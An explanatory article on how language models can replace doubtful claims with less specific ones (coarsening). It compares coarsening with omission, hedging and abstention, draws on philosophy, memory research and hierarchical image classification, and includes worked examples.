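# Replacing uncertain claims with less specific ones in language model answers

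## Keeping, coarsening or omitting a doubtful claim

Language models sometimes make false claims when they answer factual questions. Often only a single detail is false, such as the exact date in an otherwise correct biography. A model that gives such a detail a low probability can state it anyway, omit it, or replace it with something vaguer that is more likely to be true, such as a decade instead of an exact year. The third option, called coarsening or backing off, replaces a claim with a less specific one that it entails, meaning one that must be true whenever the original is.

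People often give a less specific answer when they don't know the exact one. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of being asked when someone was born. A parent gives the full date, someone who knows the person only as a celebrity gives a year or a decade, and a stranger admits to not knowing. Language models may have the same kind of partial knowledge. In December 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, and the sampled answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is correct. The model seems to have had the right year but not the day, and it gave a full date anyway.

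### A ladder for one birth date

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model's confidence in a claim is its numerical estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. That confidence might be high for Earhart's nationality, profession and even birth year, but low for the day. The date can be given at several granularities, or levels of detail. Listing these versions from finest to coarsest gives a specificity ladder, in which each version follows logically from the one before. The confidences below are invented for illustration.

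| Rung | Invented confidence | Chosen at threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Earhart was born on 24 July 1897 | 0.55 | |
| Earhart was born in July 1897 | 0.70 | |
| Earhart was born in 1897 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Earhart was born in the 1890s | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Earhart was born in the nineteenth century | 0.99 | |
| Earhart was born | 1.00 | |

Goren and colleagues select the most specific version of a claim whose confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, confidence is too low for the day and the month but high enough for the year, so the answer reads "born in 1897". At 0.95, confidence is too low for the year as well, so the answer gives the 1890s.

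Confidence ought to rise on the way down, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose that A entails B.

1. B is true in every case in which A is true, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).
2. No probability is negative, so P(B) ≥ P(A).

In the table, the step from "July 1897" to "1897" adds 0.16, the probability that Earhart was born in 1897 but in another month.

The argument holds only if every step is an entailment. This is not guaranteed when a model writes its own ladders, but invalid steps seem to be a minor problem. Goren and colleagues inspected 582 steps by hand and judged 96.2% valid. Most of the faulty steps changed a different part of the claim instead of making the intended part less specific.

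### Reported confidences can break the rule

The proof applies to probabilities, but the confidence score that a model reports, or that a researcher computes from its answers, need not follow the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgments often departed from probability theory in systematic ways that resemble human errors.

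Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, wrote a more general and a more specific version of each of 517 uncertain claims and had seven models rate how likely each version was to be true. On average, the models gave the more general version a higher probability than the original only about 72% of the time. GPT-4o did so 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the method used to obtain its probabilities. These figures probably overstate how often the models get the order wrong, because a tie counted as a failure, and a model that rates two claims at 90% each has not put them in the wrong order. The models are also old by now.

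Newer models do better on at least one version of the test. A conjunction ("A and B") entails each of its parts, so it should never get a higher score than either part. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 English items of this type. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors on them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

A low violation rate can mislead, however, because it may mean only that the scores barely vary. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) took questions that need two steps of reasoning and compared each with its own second step, with the answer to the first step supplied. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. When a Qwen reasoning model was asked to state its confidence,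 it broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because nearly all its scores were close to 100%. When confidence was measured instead by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed, the violation rate was 31%. The test used related questions rather than dates and decades, so the 31% does not carry over directly to a ladder.

Random noise alone can produce reversals. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on human judgment, uses such noise to explain why people sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Each estimate contains random error, which can swap the order of two estimates when their true values are close together. Neighbouring rungs are often that close. In the invented table, the scores for the 1890s and the nineteenth century differ by only 0.03, so an error of a few points in either score could reverse their order.

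This matters because the selection rule stops at the first rung that clears the threshold. If noise raises the full date's score to 0.82 and the threshold is 0.8, the rule selects the full date, whatever the scores further down. Goren and colleagues address the ordering problem in their scoring prompt, which gives the model the original claim's confidence score and instructs it to score anything that follows from that claim at least as high. This is sensible, but part of the order on their ladders then comes from the prompt and is little evidence of the model's knowledge. The instruction also leaves any error in the original claim's score uncorrected.

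### The same sentence, treated four ways

Coarsening has three close relatives. Suppose a user has asked who Amelia Earhart was, and the model doubts the day of her birth.

| Treatment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Coarsening | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897. |
| Omission | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator. |
| Abstention | I don't know. |
| Hedging | Amelia Earhart was an American aviator, probably born on July 24, 1897. |

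Omission, which Goren and colleagues call redaction, deletes the doubtful claim without replacing it. It is still an option. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to train a model to attach a confidence score to each claim in a long answer, so that a system can select claims by score.

Abstention means declining to answer the whole question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as refusing to answer a query, but also uses the term for a spectrum of responses that includes expressions of uncertainty. The narrow sense is more useful for comparison, because "probably 24 July", unlike "I don't know", gives the user an answer.

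Hedging keeps the specific claim and adds a marker of doubt. If a date is wrong, the user still gets the wrong date, along with a warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such warnings are of little use. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key piece of information missing, and recorded any hedges the models added without being asked. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but as a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, hedges scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

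An advantage of hedging over coarsening is that the reader can see the doubt. A reader who sees "born in 1897" cannot tell whether the model was unsure of the exact date or left it out for brevity. Goren and colleagues recommend that systems disclose coarsening in high-stakes settings. An answer can also combine the two methods, as in "born in 1897, probably in July", which coarsens the date to the year and hedges the month.

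### Why the choice is local

Only one of the four answers above, the abstention, omits that Earhart was an aviator. That loss is small when the answer is a single sentence, but abstaining from a biography of several paragraphs because of one doubtful date would be absurd. The model therefore has to make the choice for smaller parts of the answer.

The usual unit is the atomic claim, a short standalone statement of one piece of information. The Earhart sentence contains three: she was American, she was an aviator, and she was born on 24 July 1897. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) based a widely used test of factual accuracy on this unit, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same definition. In biographies written by ChatGPT at the time, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 atomic claims per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did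 not, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been wrong about part of it. Systems that coarsen long texts therefore begin by splitting them into atomic claims, and *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) sets the granularity of each claim separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole response.

Errors have become rarer since 2023, which if anything strengthens the case against withholding a whole answer because of one error, since the fewer errors an answer contains, the more true claims are lost with it. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of claims from the older o3 were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error, while its average response also contained 7.7 correct claims. For GPT-5 in its thinking mode, the two error rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August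 Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts selected for difficulty.

### Measuring the trade

Two quantities describe what an edit gains and loses. Risk is the share of stated claims that are false or unsupported. Retained information is the share of the original answer's information that remains after the edit. Several papers, including one by Goren and colleagues, call retained information "coverage". This can be confusing, because Sadi and colleagues and many others use that word for the share of questions that a model answers at all.

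Suppose the model had given the birth date as 14 July 1897, which is the wrong day. One of the answer's three atomic claims is then false, so the risk is one third. Coarsening the date to "1897" reduces the risk to zero and keeps much of the information. Omitting the date also reduces the risk to zero but loses all information about the birth. Abstaining removes every claim, including the useful ones. Hedging keeps the false date, so a checker who ignores the word "probably" still counts one error in three claims.

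Nobody knows in advance which claims are false, so a system has to rely on confidence scores, which help only if they reflect how likely each claim is to be true. The standard test is calibration, in which about 80% of the claims that a model scores at 0.8 should be true. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the risk that a retained claim is false below about one in five. (Calibration can also mean fitting a threshold on held-out data.) Calibration isn't enough, because the scores must also separate true claims from false ones. As Matta and colleagues point out, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. Such scores would be useless for coarsening, since a threshold could only keep all the original claims or coarsen all of them.

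### Where to stop

Even with perfect confidence scores, optimizing a system only for accuracy would favor vacuous claims, which are true but tell the asker nothing that the question did not already imply. The last rung of the ladder, "Earhart was born", is one example. Yona and colleagues give the example of "Earth" as an answer to a question about where someone was born. Min and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own test, where a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

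Goren and colleagues show a biography of the film director George Cukor, written by a small open model, in which 69.77% of the claims were unsupported. Coarsening with the threshold at 98 out of 100 reduced that share to 16.67% but kept only 17.92% of the information. One of the remaining facts is that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

Accuracy cannot determine how specific a claim should be. A confidence threshold is one way to choose the level of detail, but somebody has to set it, and the right setting depends on how much harm an error would do. Measures of informativeness, meaning how far a claim narrows down the possibilities, can be used to estimate what the less specific claim is worth. Its worth also depends on the reader, since "the 1890s" is enough for someone sorting aviators by generation but not for a genealogist.

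It is unclear whether models coarsen claims without being told to. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) describe how a cooperative speaker unfamiliar with the name Allan Peiper might call him an Australian, a cyclist or simply a person, depending on what the context supports. The models they tested mostly preferred specific completions, even for invented names and even when correct generic alternatives were available. Those models came from Pythia, a family of research models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

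## Truth against informativeness in philosophy and memory research, 1952 to 2022

The conflict between being right and being informative is older than language models. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) developed a way to measure how much information a statement carries. They list all the ways things could be that a simple language can describe, and define a statement's content as the set of possibilities it rules out. "Born in 1897" has more content than "born in the 1890s" because it also rules out the other nine years of that decade.

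Each possibility has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability P of a statement is the total weight of the possibilities that it leaves open. This is a logical probability, fixed before anyone looks at the evidence, and it is different from a speaker's confidence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures on it:

- content = 1 − P
- information = log₂(1/P), counted in bits

Both measures grow as the probability falls, but their values change very differently along a specificity ladder. Suppose everyone already knows that Amelia Earhart was born in the nineteenth century and considers each day of that century equally likely.

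| Claim | Content | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1890s | 0.9 | 3.3 bits |
| Born in 1897 | 0.99 | 6.6 bits |
| Born in July 1897 | 0.9992 | 10.2 bits |
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 0.99997 | 15.2 bits |

A claim that gives only the decade has nine tenths of the maximum content, but about a fifth as many bits of information as the full date. How much a less specific claim seems to lose therefore depends on the measure. Later measures that count how many entities fit a claim have the same problem.

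Neither measure is enough by itself to choose an answer. A vacuous claim has a probability of 1 and scores zero on both. A contradiction rules out everything, so it has the most content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result and call a contradiction "too informative to be true".

### Answering as a bet

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi treats accepting an answer as a bet in which the stakes are truth and information instead of money.

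An example in *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) makes it easy to compare Levi's formula with the paper's own. Four law schools have accepted a student called Latif. Of earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. A guess about where Latif will go can name one school or several, and each extra school makes the guess more likely to be correct but less specific.

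Levi's formula, as Dorst and Mandelkern restate it, is:

value = P(answer) − q × (share of the possibilities that the answer leaves open)

Here P is the speaker's own confidence, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for boldness. Every answer loses q times the share of possibilities it leaves open, so vaguer answers lose more, and a true answer gains 1 point. When q is at most 1, any true answer scores higher than any false one.

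Adding a school to the answer raises P by that school's probability and increases the penalty by q/4. The best answer therefore includes every school whose probability is above q/4. A timid speaker with q = 0.4 includes all four. At q = 0.6 NYU drops out, and at q = 0.9 so does Stanford. Harvard never drops out, because its probability is above 0.25 and q/4 can't be. With these probabilities, even the boldest speaker that Levi allows would say "Yale or Harvard", although plenty of people would just say "Yale".

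Dorst and Mandelkern also object that the theory can rank a contradiction above a reasonable guess, which a theory of good answers should not do. Suppose the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale. "Yes" is worth 0.38 − q/2, which is negative for any q above 0.76. The contradiction "he will and he won't" leaves nothing open and is never true, so it is worth zero. A speaker that bold would have to rank the contradiction above "yes", though still below "no".

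### The "Good Guesses" formula

Dorst and Mandelkern multiply where Levi subtracts:

value = P(answer) × J^(share of the possibilities that the answer rules out)

A guess is worth nothing if it is false, and otherwise its value rises with the number of possibilities it rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. When J = 1, only truth matters. The table applies the formula to four values of J, with the best answer in bold.

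| Answer | P | Share ruled out | J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 0.88 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As J falls, the best answer changes from naming one school to naming two at J = 10.25, three at 2.80 and all four at 1.67, even though the probabilities stay the same. Two people with identical evidence can therefore give answers that differ in how specific they are, without either making a mistake.

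How specific a guess is also depends on how likely each option is. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a race between five horses whose chances of winning are 40%, 38%, 18%, 3% and 1%. A guesser with J = 12 would name only Yale in the law-school case but would name two horses here, because the second horse is almost as likely to win as the first.

The formula also explains why some fairly safe answers sound odd. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance of being true, slightly better than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%, yet nobody would include NYU and leave out Harvard. Replacing NYU with Harvard raises the probability to 88%, and the answer still names three schools, so it rules out just as much. The odd answer therefore can't be the best one at any value of J.

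Whether a guess is good also depends on the question. If someone asks only whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" and "no" each rule out one of two possibilities, so the better guess is the more probable one, which is "no" (62% to 38%). Someone who gives that answer can still sensibly guess "Yale" when asked where he will go.

Dorst and Mandelkern use this to explain the conjunction fallacy, the human error that *Surprisingly Rational* attributes to noise. They suggest that people who rate "A and B" above "A" are judging how good each statement would be as a guess, and a more specific statement can be a better guess even though it is less likely. If they are right, averaging more ratings would not remove all the reversed scores on a specificity ladder.

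The formula suits a choice among four law schools better than a long series of increasingly specific answers, where someone first has to decide which possibilities the question covers. Suppose the question is on which day of the nineteenth century Earhart was born, with the invented confidences of 0.96 for the decade, 0.86 for the year and 0.70 for the month. The year scores higher than the decade once J passes 3.4, but the month scores higher than the year only if J exceeds five billion. The year already rules out 99% of the days, so the month can rule out less than one percentage point more. A measure in bits would not level off in this way. If the question is instead in which month of 1897 she was born, a J of about 1.25 is enough for the month to score higher than the year.

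Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, keeps the trade-off but argues that this way of calculating it violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and he develops an alternative that satisfies them. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, offer a more minimal account of which guesses are permissible. Teague, in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, objects that the dependence on a question raises a puzzle for theories of guessing, and perhaps for theories of belief and knowledge too. The formula is best read as one worked-out version of the idea that a good answer balances probability against specificity, and that idea doesn't depend on the formula.

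### What a vague answer implies

These formulas leave out what an answer tells the listener about the speaker. The philosopher H. P. Grice explained how listeners infer this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his example, A is planning a holiday in France with B and would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." A will conclude that B doesn't know which town C lives in, although B hasn't said so.

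1. Grice assumes that people in a conversation normally cooperate. One thing this requires is giving as much information as the other person needs, which he calls the maxim of quantity.
2. A needs at least the town to judge the detour, and B knows this. B's answer gives less than A needs.
3. Nothing suggests that B is refusing to help, so there must be some other reason for the shortfall.
4. Cooperation also requires speakers not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. This belongs to the maxim of quality.
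5. If B doesn't know the town, naming one would break that rule. The vague answer then makes sense as the most that B can properly say.
6. B can expect A to reason this way and does nothing to prevent it. B therefore implies, without stating it, that B does not know the town.

The implication is weaker than an entailment, because B could cancel it by adding "I know the town, but I promised not to tell" without making the original statement false. It also disappears if the listener didn't need the detail. Someone who asks who Amelia Earhart was and hears "an aviator born in 1897" has no reason to suspect ignorance, but someone who asks for her date of birth and gets only the year has reason to suspect that the speaker doesn't know the full date. So listeners can infer doubt from a coarse claim when it is less specific than what they asked for, but otherwise the doubt stays hidden. Srinivas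 and colleagues' cooperative speaker comes from this tradition.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that when the same quantity was stated in different units, such as "1 year", "12 months" and "365 days", consumers considered estimates in finer units more precise and had more confidence in them. If the same holds for dates, a speaker who guesses an exact day and gets it wrong gives the listener both a false date and unwarranted confidence in it, because the listener takes the precision as a sign that the speaker knows.

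### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

People sometimes prefer a precise estimate that is wrong to a vague one that is correct. The psychologists Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which people ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the items. Respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the correct number was 159, and said which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose "140–150", even though only "50–300" contains the correct number.

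The narrow estimate's upper end was only nine countries short, and its midpoint, 145, was slightly closer to the truth than the wide estimate's midpoint, 175. The item shows that people will accept a small error in exchange for precision, but not that they would accept a precise answer that is badly wrong. Language models can make errors that large, for example by getting a birth date wrong by decades.

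Yaniv and Foster's model makes room for this difference. It adds up two things that listeners dislike:

penalty = (error ÷ width) + α × ln(width)

The error is the distance from the midpoint of the estimate to the truth, and α is the weight that the listener puts on informativeness. Dividing the error by the width penalizes the same miss more heavily when the estimate is narrower. "120–140" and "130–132" miss 159 by almost the same distance, but their scaled errors are about 1.5 and 14. In the United Nations example, the narrow estimate has a scaled error of 1.4 and the wide one 0.06, while the logarithms of their widths are 2.3 and 5.5. The narrow estimate therefore scores better for any α above about 0.42. If the narrow estimate had been "40–50", its scaled error would have been 11.4, and it would have scored better only for an α above 3.5.

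The logarithm has the same effect here as in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, which is expressed in bits. Narrowing an estimate from a century to a decade adds as much informativeness as narrowing it from a decade to a year, because both make the estimate ten times narrower.

If a speaker expects to be off by e, the penalty is smallest when the answer has a width of e/α. People should therefore widen their answers in proportion to the error they expect, and the 1997 paper tested something close to this. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions. One group chose among scales of different coarseness, such as centuries, decades and single years, and answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Within each person's answers, the correlation between the logarithms of width and error averaged 0.82 in this group and was above 0.7 in the others.

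The hit rates in the casual-conversation group are the clearest evidence that people give exact answers when they know a lot and coarse ones when they know little. Answers on the finest scale were correct 56% of the time, and answers on the second-coarsest scale 51% of the time. Yaniv and Foster estimate that only 5% of the answers would have been correct if people had used the finest scale for every question. Matching the scale to their knowledge kept people's accuracy roughly the same across most of the scales.

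That level was low, and it stayed low in another group, who were told to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of their ranges contained it, and the ranges were not significantly wider than the casual group's. To reach 95%, the typical person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. For example, someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have had to give a range from below zero to 740 million.

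Psychologists usually attribute such results to overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster add that people don't like to say useless things, even when told to be cautious. They also point out that a speaker gets credit for an informative answer immediately, while an error may emerge much later or never. In an essay on overconfidence, Dorst and Mandelkern defend narrow estimates on similar grounds. The 1997 results can't separate the two explanations, because nobody in the study rated how likely each range was to be correct.

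### Choosing grain size by confidence

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) did collect such ratings in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*. "Grain size" is the memory researchers' term for granularity. In the first of three experiments, 40 students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about quantities, each at two levels of detail. For instance, they gave a 2-year range and a 10-year range for when the Berlin Wall fell. They then picked one of the two answers to each question, imagining themselves as expert witnesses before a government committee.

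The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time. Overall, 32% of narrow answers and 75% of wide answers were correct, and the answers they chose to give were correct 59% of the time. They chose sensibly, since the narrow answer was correct in 50% of the cases where they picked it but would have been correct in only 21% of the cases where they picked the wide one.

The researchers compared two explanations of how people chose between a narrow answer and a wide one. Under a confidence threshold, a person gives the narrow answer if it seems likely enough to be true and otherwise gives the wide one. Under an expected-value rule, a person compares the two answers, considering both how likely each is to be true and what it would be worth if true. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a correct narrow answer earns 2 shekels, a correct wide answer earns 1, and any error costs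 1. A narrow answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.8 shekels on average. If the wide answer has a 65% chance, it is worth 0.3, so the narrow one is better. If the wide answer has a 95% chance, it is worth 0.9, so the wide one is better. A person using a threshold would make the same choice in both cases, because the narrow answer's chance of being right hasn't changed.

The third experiment used these payoffs for half the questions. For the other half, a correct narrow answer earned 5 shekels. The higher reward raised the share of narrow answers from 19% to 29%, and the estimated threshold fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A threshold rule correctly predicted about 90% of choices, while a rule that compared the two confidences predicted 76%.

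So people seem to use a shortcut. That doesn't refute "Good Guesses", since Dorst and Mandelkern describe the problem a guesser solves and leave open which mental steps solve it. But the shortcut led students to coarsen more than the money justified. With 5 shekels at stake, the narrow answer was the better bet whenever its chance of being right was more than a third of the wide answer's. Across the experiment, students gave their narrow answers a 35% chance of being right on average and their wide ones 60%, a ratio far above one third, yet they chose the wide answer on 71% of the 5-shekel questions. Even so, their choices earned 14.6 shekels on average, against 9.3 for always answering wide and 3.5 for always answering narrow.

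In the second experiment, 32 students were more overconfident about their narrow answers than their wide ones. On average, they gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being correct, and 28% were. They gave their wide answers a 71% chance, and 65% were correct. When a narrow and a wide answer had the same confidence rating, the wide one was correct about 26 percentage points more often, so using one threshold for both let through too many narrow answers. Ratings that rise as answers become less specific, as they did here, can still rise too little for a single threshold to work.

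These experiments offered only two ranges per question, and the researchers had picked the widths so that about 30% of narrow answers and 70% of wide ones would be correct. The results are therefore better evidence of how people choose between two given ranges than of how they find a level of detail on their own.

### Witnesses and fading memories

Studies of memory for events suggest that people adjust the level of detail even when they aren't given options to choose from. Goldsmith and colleagues recount a 1996 study by Fisher in which people described a filmed robbery, some soon after seeing it and some 40 days later. The later reports contained as many statements as the early ones, and about 90% of the statements were correct in both, although Fisher had expected accuracy to fall. Accuracy held up because the later statements were less specific, as two independent judges confirmed, so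 measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed any forgetting.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005), in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, studied this in two laboratory experiments using a fictitious eyewitness transcript that contained many quantities. People usually remember the gist of an event longer than its details, so a witness who has forgotten the exact time may still know that it was late afternoon. Participants again tended to give coarse answers when they had little confidence in the finer ones. Weber and Brewer (2008), in *Eyewitness recall*, examined the role of confidence in the level of detail that eyewitnesses choose. Later researchers also cite this work as support for the threshold rule.

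### When no answer is good enough

A confidence threshold alone doesn't rule out uselessly vague answers. Someone who has no idea when the film *Snow White* came out could meet an 80% threshold by saying "sometime between 1880 and 1970". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, doubted that people would say this and proposed that speakers also have a minimum standard of informativeness. On this account, speakers who know enough give the most precise answer that meets both standards. When they know too little, no answer meets both, because any answer precise enough to be informative falls below the confidence threshold.

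Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students 20 moderately hard questions and 20 very hard ones, all with numerical answers. They let the students answer with ranges as wide as they liked, told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. If people simply widened an answer until their confidence passed a fixed threshold, their confidence should have fallen below that threshold equally rarely on both sets.

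Students often gave answers that fell below their own confidence threshold. Ackerman and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold from the level of confidence at which answers became common, and it averaged 69%. On the moderately hard questions, 27% of answers fell below the threshold, and on the very hard ones 45% did. A different method of estimating the threshold gave higher rates, 35% and 56%, but the same pattern. Only 37% of answers to the very hard questions were correct. A wide enough range would have been right every time, but when students knew too little, they preferred an answer they doubted to one so wide that it sounded ridiculous.

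Ackerman and Goldsmith then tested two other explanations. The first was that students felt free to guess because their confidence rating served as a warning, but a group that gave no ratings at this stage chose ranges of about the same width. The second was that the very hard questions differed in some way besides difficulty. To test this, a further experiment used only very hard questions, but students first read short texts that contained the exact answers to half of them. Students again gave far fewer below-threshold answers where they knew more, at 25% for the questions the texts covered and 45% for the rest.

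In the last experiment, students could also say "don't know". They did so for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others, even though they could always have given a huge range. Below-threshold answers fell to 17% overall, from 35% when everyone had to answer. In Ackerman and Goldsmith's account, people usually say "don't know" because they have no answer that is both likely enough and informative enough, and rarely because they have nothing to say.

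The option to say "don't know" barely improved accuracy on very hard questions. Students got 39% of the ones they chose to answer right, compared with 37% in the experiment where they had to answer everything. Their average confidence in those answers was 69%, compared with 60%. They had withheld the answers they doubted most, but on questions this hard their doubts were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that people also avoid saying "don't know" too many times in a row, which would lead them to give some weak guesses.

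The minimum standard for informativeness depends on the question and the audience. While preparing the experiments, Ackerman and Goldsmith asked Israeli students to judge which ranges were too wide to be worth giving. The judges accepted "1920–1950" for the year Franklin Roosevelt first won the presidency. They rejected the equally wide "1900–1930" for the year David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister, immigrated. Every Israeli high-school student learns about Ben-Gurion's arrival, so the range added nothing to what the judges already knew. Ackerman and Goldsmith expect that American judges might have reversed the two verdicts.

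## Choosing the level of detail under an error limit, 2012 to early 2024

The students in Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments could decide how much error to accept. Computer-vision researchers built image classifiers that also vary how specific their answers are, but they fixed the error limit in advance. The classifier must be as informative as possible while being wrong at most, say, 10% of the time. Images suit this problem because category hierarchies already exist for them. WordNet, a database of English words, places golden retrievers under dogs and dogs under animals, so a classifier can answer "dog" when the breed is uncertain.

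Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), set out the problem. Despite the title, their method coarsens labels and never adds a "probably". They count a label as correct if it is the image's true class or any broader class that contains it. Perfect accuracy is then easy to reach, because the broadest label in the tree, "entity", is true of everything. To discourage this, they give each correct label a reward equal to the information it carries:

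reward = log₂(classes in the whole tree) − log₂(classes under the label)

A wrong label receives no reward. If every class is equally probable beforehand, the reward for a correct label equals Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of information in bits. The task is to maximize the average reward while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum.

### Searching over one multiplier

The paper illustrates the task with a tree of four classes. Cars and boats are vehicles, dogs and birds are animals, and all four are entities. A correct answer of "dog" earns 2 bits, "animal" earns 1 bit, and "entity" earns nothing.

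The accuracy floor applies to all the images together, which makes it awkward to choose a label for any one of them. Deng and colleagues get around this with a standard tool from optimization, the Lagrange multiplier. They replace the floor with a bonus, λ, for every correct label. Each image then gets the label with the highest value of

(reward + λ) × P(label)

P(label) is the classifier's probability that the label is correct. For a broad label, it is the sum of the probabilities of the specific classes it covers. Increasing λ shifts the choice from more informative labels toward labels that are more likely to be correct.

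Suppose a classifier gives a blurred photo a probability of 0.60 for dog, 0.30 for bird, 0.06 for car and 0.04 for boat. "Animal" then has a probability of 0.90, and the three serious candidates are worth:

- "dog": (2 + λ) × 0.60
- "animal": (1 + λ) × 0.90
- "entity": λ × 1

"Dog" wins when λ is below 1, "animal" wins between 1 and 9, and "entity" wins above 9.

The same λ applies to every image. The table adds two more invented photos, a clear one (0.95 for dog, 0.99 for animal) and a confusing one (0.40 for dog, 0.15 for bird, 0.30 for car and 0.15 for boat). The probabilities are assumed to be calibrated.

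| λ | Clear photo | Blurred photo | Confusing photo | Expected accuracy | Average correct information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | dog | dog | dog | 65% | 1.30 bits |
| 1 to 1.33 | dog | animal | dog | 75% | 1.20 bits |
| 1.33 to 9 | dog | animal | entity | 95% | 0.93 bits |
| 9 to 22.75 | dog | entity | entity | 98% | 0.63 bits |
| 22.75 to 99 | animal | entity | entity | 99.7% | 0.33 bits |

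Raising λ never lowers accuracy, so a binary search can find the right value. If accuracy is below the floor, the search tries a higher λ, and otherwise a lower one. With a floor of 90%, it would converge on 1.33, where accuracy jumps from 75% to 95%, so no value gives exactly 90%. Deng and colleagues prove that the search finds the best possible classifier if the probabilities vary smoothly across images, a condition that rules out jumps like this one.

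The label for the confusing photo changes directly from "dog" to "entity" because "animal" would raise the chance of being right only from 40% to 55%, too little to justify giving up a bit of information. Deng and colleagues also tested a plain confidence threshold, which ignores this comparison and picks the most informative label whose probability clears the threshold. At the same accuracy, it delivered a smaller amount of correct information. Goren and colleagues' 2026 method uses a similar rule on a ladder.

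Making an answer less specific can even increase the amount of correct information it gives. Answering "dog" with a 0.40 probability of being right gives 0.8 bits on average, while answering "animal" with a probability of 0.90 gives 0.9. In a test with 57 classes, a classifier that always named an exact class was right 39.1% of the time and so received 39.1% of the maximum reward. When Deng and colleagues let it choose less specific classes solely to maximize the reward, with no minimum accuracy, its accuracy rose to 58.3% and its reward to 41.2% of the maximum.

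Their largest test had 7,404 classes. At the time, the best classifiers were right only 16.7% of the time when choosing among 10,000 classes. When required to be at least 90% accurate, the method named an exact class for 19% of images, gave an intermediate label for 64% and answered "entity" for 17%. The "entity" answers are uninformative but count as correct, and without them accuracy would be about 88%.

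The method also helps with classes missing from the training data. The researchers removed five classes, including German shepherds and ambulances, from the training data and the tree. An ordinary classifier gets every image of these classes wrong, because the right answer isn't among its options, but theirs often gave a correct broader label.

### Climbing from the best guess

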